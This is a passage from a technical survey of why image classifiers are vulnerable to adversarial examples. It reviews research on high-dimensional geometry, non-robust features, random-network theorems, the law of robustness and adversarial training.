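The two halves can have any shape, because of all the shapes that cover half the sphere, a plain half-sphere has the fewest points near it. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the formula puts about one point in seven million farther than ε from a given half. A step of 0.1 is short, since two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

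### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere it lies on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

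A gradient search along the inner sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The correct label never changed because the search stayed on the sphere. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that makes some errors has this problem. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

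Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the height, in standard deviations, that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1% this height is 2.33, so the distance in 500 dimensions is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Errors are furthest from typical points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. But even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator, where most points are.

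Parameter count made little difference to the relation between a network's error rate and the distance to its nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In every design, the distance was close to the maximum possible for the network's error rate. More parameters could still affect this distance by changing the error rate.

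The simplest network squares its weighted sums, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1, and they did when it was trained on an unlimited supply of new points. When it was trained on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of the coefficients were outside that range. The effects of these coefficients cancel at a typical point, but a search can find the rare points where they don't.

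This fits the first step of the overparameterisation hypothesis, since the limited training set allowed solutions that differ only on rare inputs. The training objective also contributed. When Gilmer and colleagues continued training from a perfect solution, the average loss fell, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Having too few parameters can also cause errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a network half the size needed for a perfect solution was bound to make some errors, although its estimated error rate was one in a billion or less.

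The theorem allows a classifier to be robust only if it makes almost no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes such a classifier for concentric spheres, which uses the distances between points instead of an ordinary network.

Handwritten digits follow the theorem less closely. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary convolutional network got 0.7% of digits wrong, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. At that error rate, the errors could have been about five times further away, so geometry can't fully explain the network's fragility.

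### A limit for every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues removed the need for any errors at all. They considered images whose values lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier gives less than half of image space. A random image from that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) gave this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correcting a slip in the original statement. U is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution over the whole image space. If the class is uniform, U is 1, and at ε = 2 nearly every image is vulnerable. A distance of 2 is small, because the diagonal of the space of CIFAR-10 images is 55 long.

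However, U is never close to 1 for photographs. At ε = 2 the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 3.6 million. Even a class spread evenly over 99.5% of the range of each colour value would exceed this, because its U would be 1/0.995³⁰⁷², or about 4.9 million, and photographs of cats are far more restricted than such a class.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised this escape and tested the effect of dimension alone by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the change stays the same in proportion to the size of the image. Adversarially trained networks behaved as predicted. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of training rather than a limit set by the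 data.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 images of digits (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 dimensions). Networks trained on the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They therefore consider image complexity more important than the number of dimensions.

Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let the classifier answer "don't know". The regions with class labels could then be small and far apart, which the theorem doesn't allow for. An attacker could still push photographs into the "don't know" region, but that would be a safer failure than a confident wrong label. The theorem is only about labels, so it can't explain why a network is 99% confident about static.

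### What happens as pictures get sharper

Enlarging digits by copying pixels adds no detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead started with high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across. Their three datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the networks had to sort by the program that made them. Testing every dataset and size with four network designs and four kinds of training or defence required 192 networks.

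They first checked whether the classes are as spread out as the theorems assume. They fitted a box around the images of each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means a more compact class. The formula above guarantees nothing about the small changes that fooled these networks unless λ is below roughly 0.0003. The average λ for the seed classes was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. These estimates are rough because they depend on tens of thousands of altered copies of the original pictures, but they are more than a thousand times the limit.

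The networks were vulnerable anyway, and more so at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
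| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15 times |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23 times |

The reduction partly reflects how change is measured. A 400 × 400 picture has 39 times as many pixels, so the total length of the change still rose, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. If the larger pictures had only been enlargements, Shafahi and colleagues' result would have allowed the best classifiers to withstand a change 6.25 times as long, so the real detail in the larger pictures came with extra fragility. Forcing a particular wrong label was not much harder than forcing any wrong label, requiring two to four times as much squared change on average.

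Compact classes make robust classifiers possible only if the classes are also far enough apart, which is generally impractical to check for real images. The experiments therefore can't separate the effects of geometry, images and network design. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the clues to the right class are weakest. Higher resolution may give networks more faint clues to rely on, which would make the data a better explanation than dimension.

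### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such clues cause adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change δ to each image:

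E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but fails under attack. Suppose that a faint texture averages +0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, and that an invisible change to the image can shift it by 0.5 in either direction. The texture helps classify ordinary photographs, but an attack can lower the average for cats to −0.2, which indicates a dog. Training still favours the feature because the loss measures only how well features predict the labels. Researchers still build on these definitions, as in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

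### Training on relabelled images

If adversarial changes exploit useful patterns, a network should be able to learn from the changes alone. The experiment that tested this had five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training photograph.
3. Alter the photograph very slightly, so that the network assigns it to that class.
4. Label the altered photograph with the wrong class, and train a new network from scratch on the resulting collection.
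5. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues made two versions of the new training set. In one they chose the wrong class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, labelling every bird "cat", for example. To a person, the labels in the first version are meaningless and those in the second are all wrong. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs, including those from a restricted version of ImageNet.

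| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most telling result is in the last row, where the network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, although the only link between the training images and the correct meaning of their labels was a change of about two brightness levels out of 255 per colour value. A network that had learned the visible shapes would have labelled test birds "cat" and scored close to zero.

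This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network's parameters, because a pattern that depended on such accidents would not help a different network classify new photographs. The result also explains why adversarial examples fool networks other than the one they were made for. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

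The experiment doesn't explain why a network uses faint patterns when visible ones are available. The training algorithm could still be the reason, and theorists later proved that gradient descent learns the fragile patterns in some simple problems.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each photograph, altered an unrelated one until both produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had some resistance to attack. They concluded that the fragility comes from the data and not from the standard training method.

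Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) weakened that conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by repeating the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. In one comparison, robust accuracy was only 12.37% for changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. Removing fragile patterns from the images was far less effective than adversarial training, so they suspect that the model also contributes to the fragility.

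### Features and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies to the relabelling experiment, Goh (2019) asked whether the alterations had also slightly strengthened visible patterns. With random labels, these patterns start out unrelated to the label, so even a slight strengthening could make them informative. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled images, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so part of the 63.3% may come from visible patterns. After training on the images relabelled by a fixed rule, it scored 6.81%, below chance, so the objection does not undermine that version of the experiment.

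*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objects on different grounds that networks can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unaltered. The wrong labels may simply pass on what the first network learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that it supports their view, because the first network could pass on only features that are useful for real photographs.

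Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples that do depend on one network's quirks. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 and ten more with different random starting weights, then searched for changes that fooled the first network while the other ten stayed correct. The search minimised

L(f, x, wrong class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

where f is the first network and the fᵢ are the other ten. These changes fooled the first network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained one only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks of the same size.

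Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting every class to the next one on the list. The table compares accuracy measured against the correct labels with accuracy measured against the shifted labels. A network that had learned the visible shapes would give the shifted labels.

| Limit on the change | Attack | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | Ordinary | 33.2% | 27.3% |
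| Total length | Fools one network only | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Each colour value | Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each colour value | Fools one network only | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the new attack, the second network learned nothing from the alterations and classified images by what people see in them. The same network can therefore have both kinds of adversarial example. The overparameterisation hypothesis predicts the second kind, since these errors vary with the random starting weights even when the design and the data stay the same. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such errors exist, but pointed out that removing them would leave the useful, non-robust features in place.

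Nakkiran also built a problem with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white with faint pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per colour value, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained to 99.9% accuracy on 10,000 such images could not withstand changes of 0.01, because fitting the wrong labels required its output to change sharply between nearly identical images. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

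This result supports the first charge better than anything in the relabelling experiment, because only an overparameterised network can memorise random labels in this way. It resembles Tanay and Griffin's result with half-black, half-white images, but in a deep network. However, the harm occurred only with both pixel noise and wrong labels, and stopping training early prevented it.

Li and colleagues questioned how useful the invisible patterns are. They trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using either ordinary labels or one of three methods that learn without labels, such as predicting hidden patches. They then used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure what it had learned. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the images with robust features reached at least 79% of the accuracy of those trained on the original photographs under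 every method. For non-robust features, the figure fell to 31% under the worst method.

Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. Li and colleagues therefore call the patterns shortcuts for a particular kind of training. The relabelling result still holds, because the patterns do predict the labels of new photographs. But the transfer results give the training objective a larger role than an explanation based on the data alone would suggest.

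### Confidence from a few pixels

Networks can also rely on unaltered parts of a photograph that mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to keep a network confident. On CIFAR-10, networks stayed confident with 95% of an image masked, even though people could make out nothing relevant in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, pixels near the border could be enough.

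They call this overinterpretation. To test whether it was a fault of particular networks, they trained new networks on only the small sets of pixels. The new networks still reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the scattered pixels contained real statistical clues to the label. Overinterpretation comes closer to explaining fooling images than adversarial examples do, because the network is confident about a masked image that is unrecognisable.

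A benchmark that rewards such clues would mislead a small network too, so this explanation doesn't require surplus parameters. Carter and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging several networks or hiding random parts of the input during training. The improvement from averaging suggests that some of the misplaced confidence varies between training runs.

### Recognisable images from adversarially trained networks

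If ordinary networks respond to patterns that people can't see, gradient ascent should produce those patterns as images that look like noise, while a network that has learned not to respond to them should produce something recognisable. Two papers from 2019 confirmed the second prediction. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied activation maximisation to adversarially trained networks and got recognisable shapes without the blurring, jitter or generators that ordinary networks need. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used gradient steps on the class scores of a single adversarially trained network to create pictures of chosen classes and fill in missing parts of photographs.

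Li and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network's internal activations matched those for a photograph. The result resembled a natural image if the network had been adversarially trained, but still looked like noise if it had not.

Ilyas and colleagues offer a partial explanation. For a problem with two Gaussian classes, they prove that adversarial training can turn the gradient closer to the line joining the class centres. A step along the gradient then makes an example of one class look more like a typical example of the other, instead of changing some fragile combination of pixels.

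Adversarial training stops the pictures from looking like noise, without requiring fewer parameters or a different update rule. This counts against the strong forms of both the overparameterisation and stochastic gradient descent explanations of hallucinated features, as training on noise did for confident errors. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that the constraints used to make ordinary networks' pictures recognisable hide patterns that those networks rely on. On this view, some apparent hallucinations are correct responses to patterns that do predict the label in photographs.

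Adversarial training is only a partial remedy. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that networks labelled with over 90% confidence, again by gradient ascent from noise. Even for the most robust networks, the samples matched human perception in only a few classes, the ones whose confidently labelled images varied in the fewest directions. For the other classes, adversarial training had made small changes to an image less effective, but the networks had not learned what the objects look like.

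## 2018–2026: does having more parameters make a network more fragile?

Softmax regression confidently classified noise as digits, so such errors do not require surplus parameters. Extra parameters could still make a network more fragile, meaning that a smaller change to an image would change its label. Theoretical results on adversarial examples mostly go against the overparameterisation hypothesis. Random networks are fragile at practically every width, and a network that fits noisy data needs a great many parameters to avoid being fragile. These theorems concern small changes to an input, so they do not directly explain why a network classifies noise confidently.

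### Networks that nobody has trained

An untrained network with random weights assigns arbitrary labels, but we can still study how far an input must move before its label changes. The theorems consider networks with a single output f(x), whose sign is the label.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for any given input x and nearly every random choice of weights, the label changes within a distance of about

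‖x‖ / √d

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is its number of dimensions. Following the gradient in small steps is enough to find the change. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the distance is 1.8% of the image's length if constants are ignored. In a uniformly mid-grey image, that is about two brightness levels out of 255 per colour value.

The restriction to shrinking layers excludes most overparameterised networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to two-layer networks with more units than input dimensions, and showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. The proof still required the number of units to be less than exponential in the input dimension. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari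 and Wu, 2022) allowed almost any activation function and removed the upper limit on width. Removing that limit ruled out the possibility that extremely wide random networks were safer.

### Why one small step is enough

Bubeck and colleagues outline the argument for an input of length √d and weights of the usual random scale. Three facts hold with high probability:

1. The output f(x) is about 1 in size.
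2. The gradient of f with respect to the input also has a length of about 1.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

A step of length 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, which is enough to reverse its sign. The input has length √d, so the step is about 1/√d as long as the input.

The output is no larger than this because the contributions of random weights mostly cancel, as in a linear classifier with random weights.

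The third fact is a version of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, proved here for untrained networks. Montanari and Wu's proof uses a weaker assumption, that the function is nearly linear only along the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues note that for two-layer ReLU networks, the same direction, up to sign, works for every input.

Very deep networks can be an exception. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* proves that random networks can compute an almost constant function if their depth grows as a power of the input dimension d. Small changes to the input then have no effect on the label, but only because the output barely depends on the input.

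### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, which the first theorems did not cover. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers them with a shorter argument. The simplest version assumes an odd activation function, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Rotated versions of an input therefore split evenly between the two labels, apart from any with an output of exactly zero. The random weights of the first layer have no preferred direction, so the original input behaves like a randomly rotated one. Concentration of measure then implies that a version with the opposite label is probably close to the original input.

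The later layers can have any width or depth and need not be random, but they must not depend on the first layer's weights, a condition that training the layers together would break. The proof also does not show how to find the adversarial example. The example's distance from the original image depends on the number of values at each position, not on the total number of dimensions. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so the guarantee is of no use for such images.

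In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) reduced the size of the adversarial perturbation to about ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the total dimension, for inputs in which most values are not close to zero. A single gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 95%. Their theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not increase too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

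### Architecture or training?

These networks are fragile because of their architecture and the usual random weights. None of them has been trained, so neither SGD nor the training images can be responsible. Daniely and Schacham point out that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including distributions that some other classifier could label robustly, so the images to be classified are not responsible either. In the concentration theorems of 2018, by contrast, fragility follows from how the inputs are spread out.

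Parameter count is not a good explanation either, because the distance is the same in narrow and extremely wide networks. But the theorems fit Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' suggestion that, away from the training images, trained networks may keep the steep slopes that their random starting weights gave them.

Results for random networks may not apply to trained ones, since training can move the weights to settings that are very unlikely at random. In a small test on MNIST, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, the square root of its 784 dimensions, so the theory for random networks would predict an adversarial example at a distance of about 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found one within a few units. The trained networks were fragile on roughly the predicted scale, but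 the experiment does not show that they were fragile for the same reason. "Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks" leaves open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones.

### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem that reverses the usual complaint about surplus parameters. Their universal law of robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is its greatest steepness anywhere. Formally, it is the smallest number L such that

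|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If L is 1, an output cannot change from −1 to +1 unless the input moves by at least 2. If L is 10, a movement of 0.2 may be enough.

The law says that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow must satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ ε √(nd/p)

where ε measures how far the training error falls below the noise level. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a self-contained proof, which combines two estimates.

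The first estimate is the probability that a single function, chosen before the labels are known, fits the noise in them. The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure in which any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. When L is small and the dimension d is large, the function is therefore almost constant on the data. It can fit the noise only if its small variations line up with the noise at the n training points. With ε held fixed, the probability of this is only about exp(−nd/L²).

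The second estimate is that a network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) appreciably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

In Zhang and colleagues' construction, the number of weights needed to fit the data perfectly grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples. A smooth fit needs a number proportional to nd, where d is the input dimension. On this account, a network with just enough parameters to memorise its data must be steep, and extra parameters make a smoother function possible.

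### What the law says about real networks

MNIST has 60,000 training images in 784 dimensions, so nd is about 47 million. For a network with one million parameters, √(nd/p) is √47, or about 7. It falls to 1 at about 47 million parameters. The table repeats the calculation for two networks from earlier sections, ignoring ε and all constants.

| Training set | n | d | Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
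| MNIST | 60,000 | 784 | 1 million | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (WRN-28-10) | 50,000 | 3,072 | 36.5 million | 2.1 |
| ImageNet (AlexNet) | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 60 million | 57 |

By this measure, even large classifiers have too few parameters to be smooth, although they have far more than they need to fit the data. But the figures show only how the bound scales, not how steep any network is. Peter works out explicit constants without trying to make them as sharp as possible. They include a factor of 1/512, which alone reduces the 7 for MNIST to less than 0.02.

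The right value for the dimension d is also uncertain. Photographs and digits fill only a tiny part of image space, so the number of independent ways in which they vary may be a better choice than the number of pixels. If handwritten digits varied in only 20 ways, the result for one million parameters would be 1.1 instead of 6.9. Peter also reports a bound that does not assume isoperimetry and holds for any data in a bounded region, but it replaces √(nd/p) with √(n/p), which is about 0.24 for the MNIST network.

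The law also applies only when the labels are noisy. If the labels are correct and follow a simple rule, a network with few parameters could fit them all with a smooth function. MNIST labels are nearly free of errors, so the law constrains an MNIST classifier much less than it would a network trained on random labels.

Peter relaxes several of the other assumptions. The law still holds for data with weaker concentration, for mixtures of different kinds of inputs, and for sequences in which each example depends on the one before. For networks with K outputs, the bound on ordinary steepness is smaller by a factor of √K (about 3 for ten classes), unless the noise is independent of the input.

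### Necessary but not sufficient

The law gives a minimum steepness for a network of a given size, but a larger network need not come close to that minimum. It can reproduce any smaller network, including a very steep one, by setting the extra weights to zero. Having enough parameters therefore makes a robust fit possible but does not guarantee that training will find one.

Theorems by Bombari and colleagues from 2023, which Peter summarises, show for two simplified kinds of network that whether adding parameters reduces fragility depends on the design. A random-features model, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the last layer is trained, stayed fragile no matter how many parameters it had. A neural tangent kernel (NTK) model, which treats a network's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights, became about as smooth as the law allows once p reached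 the order of nd, provided it had suitable activation functions.

The two models can have the same number of parameters and differ in robustness, so parameter count alone does not determine how fragile a network is. The law is therefore evidence against the claim that surplus parameters inevitably do harm, but it is not evidence that they protect ordinary networks.

### Distance to the decision boundary

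The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure of a classifier's fragility. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the constant ten times as large without moving the boundary between classes. The constant also depends on the steepest point anywhere in image space, which may be far from any photograph.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label. Their theorem covers a finite collection of classifiers and takes p to be the logarithm of its size, which plays the role of the number of parameters. If p is at least n, every classifier in the collection that fits the training data too well has a stability of at most about

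√(p/(nd))

up to constants and a second term of about 1/√d. "Too well" means that its training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in the collection achieves on new data. The theorem also assumes isoperimetry and that even the best classifier in the collection makes some errors, because of noisy labels or because the collection contains no perfect classifier.

When p is about n, the limit is 1/√d. For inputs of length about 1, as isoperimetry usually implies, this is the same scale as the distance in the theorems on random networks. Networks just large enough to memorise their data are therefore about as fragile as untrained ones. To keep the average distance from shrinking as d grows, p must be of order nd.

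For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar limit on a related quantity, the score's average size divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio does not depend on the score's scale, because multiplying the score by ten multiplies both numbers by ten.

They then trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until training accuracy reached at least 99%. To estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary, they attacked it with increasingly large changes until the network's label changed. Stability rose with width and then levelled off. Test accuracy also rose with width. Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks whose units output a step instead of a ReLU showed the same trend.

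The eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks had between about 1.2 million and 36 million parameters. All had more parameters than the 50,000 images but fewer than nd, which is 154 million. In this range, the theorem's upper limit on stability rises with width, but stability itself need not rise. The measured trend is the opposite of what would be expected if surplus parameters made networks more fragile. However, the fully connected networks were poor classifiers, with about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an attack can overestimate the distance to misclassification by missing a smaller change.

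von Berg and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent or SGD favours stable classifiers. If it does, that preference could explain why the wider networks did better, since the extra parameters only make stability possible.

### Very wide networks that fit the noise

Even an unlimited number of parameters does not protect a network from adversarial attack if it fits every noisy label exactly. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studied networks so wide that the NTK approximation describes their training. The networks perform regression, which means they predict a number instead of a class. A network's adversarial risk is the average, over test inputs, of the largest squared error an attacker can cause by moving the input by at most r.

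They first found the best rate that any method can guarantee. For a true function of smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has, the adversarial risk shrinks like

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The first term remains even with unlimited data, because the attacker moves the input and the true function may have a different value at the new point. The second term is the ordinary error from learning from n examples. With dimension d = 5 and smoothness s = 3, ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. Hou and colleagues proved that very wide networks reach this optimal rate if s is more than d/2 and training stops at the right time. In this setting, neither the excess parameters nor gradient descent causes avoidable fragility.

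The result changes if training continues until the network fits every example. Hou and colleagues proved that the adversarial risk is then at least a constant times

log(n rᵈ)

when the labels contain Gaussian noise and n rᵈ grows without limit. The quantity n rᵈ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach, and each of them carries its own error. A network that fits them all reproduces these errors, so the attacker can move the input to the point with the worst one. Among 100 points the largest error is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and among 10,000 it is about 3.9.

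This argument does not depend on how the network came to fit the labels, so the same harm would occur with any algorithm and any number of parameters that allow an exact fit. Nakkiran's network for black-and-white images lost its robustness in a similar way.

A model can have low ordinary test error and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Hou and colleagues analysed a method that fits each noisy label with a narrow spike and follows the true function elsewhere. As the data increase, its ordinary error goes to zero because few test points land on a spike, but its adversarial risk grows without limit because an attacker can move the input onto one. When they trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten points, it developed similar spikes at the noisy training points. In three further experiments, including one that predicted diabetes progression from ten measurements, adversarial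 risk fell early in training and then rose.

These results hold for a fixed number of dimensions, and photographs have too many for the argument to apply directly. With 60,000 training points, inputs between 0 and 1, and r = 0.3, n rᵈ is only 0.35 even in ten dimensions, so an attacker would rarely have a training point within reach. In thousands of dimensions, it is practically zero.

The fixed dimension also explains why unlimited width does not help here, despite the law of robustness. As more points fill a fixed space, they get closer together, and any function that fits their conflicting labels has to be steep. Peter cites a bound on this steepness that grows like n^(1/d), regardless of the number of parameters. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 3 in ten dimensions but only 1.01 in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, so this crowding matters much less for images.

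Good test accuracy can come before robustness even when the labels contain no errors. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) shows this in a linear model with more weights than training examples. The model's weights combine the useful signal with irrelevant parts of the training examples. On a random test point the irrelevant parts mostly cancel, so the predictions can be accurate, but an attacker can choose a change to the input that makes them add up. Reducing this sensitivity takes more training examples than reducing ordinary test error does. Having too little data for the number of weights is therefore harmful in this model, as the overparameterisation hypothesis suggests.

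### Size and adversarial training in practice

Experiments with adversarial training test the effect of network size on images more directly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) trained networks on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps while keeping the total change to the image within a fixed limit. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but under adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks of the same type learned to resist the attack.

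One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Network | Unaltered images | One-step attack (FGSM) | Many-step attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
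| Adversarial | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wider network was more accurate in every column, under both kinds of training, but width mattered much less than the training objective. Widening the ordinary network raised its accuracy under the many-step attack by less than 3 percentage points, whereas adversarial training raised it by more than 40. These results agree with the law of robustness, since size helped, and with the warning that size is not sufficient.

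Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through and then declined, even as it kept improving on the training images. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually doesn't decline like this. Stopping training at the peak worked as well as nearly all the improvements to adversarial training proposed by then. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Fu and Wang that predicts a similar loss of robustness in very wide networks after prolonged adversarial training.

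Rice and colleagues found that larger networks could still reach better robust accuracy, so making the network smaller was not the remedy for robust overfitting. The decline in robust accuracy depended on how long training went on, although a network without surplus parameters could not have fit the altered training images so closely.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic training images. Its best network correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack with the same limit of 8 levels, about 3 percentage points above the previous record. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) then raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the trained network's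 features.

Increasing size and data together therefore improves robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that approaching this limit by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some attacks changed a picture so much that it no longer clearly showed its original class.

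## 2018–2026: does gradient descent prefer fragile solutions?

Extra parameters make a robust network possible, but training may not find one. For several simple problems, theorists have proved that gradient descent ends at a fragile network even though a robust one fits the data equally well. Most of these proofs leave out random batches, so they concern gradient descent in general. Experiments give some evidence on whether SGD's randomness, or choosing SGD over another optimiser, affects robustness.

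### Weights that training never changes

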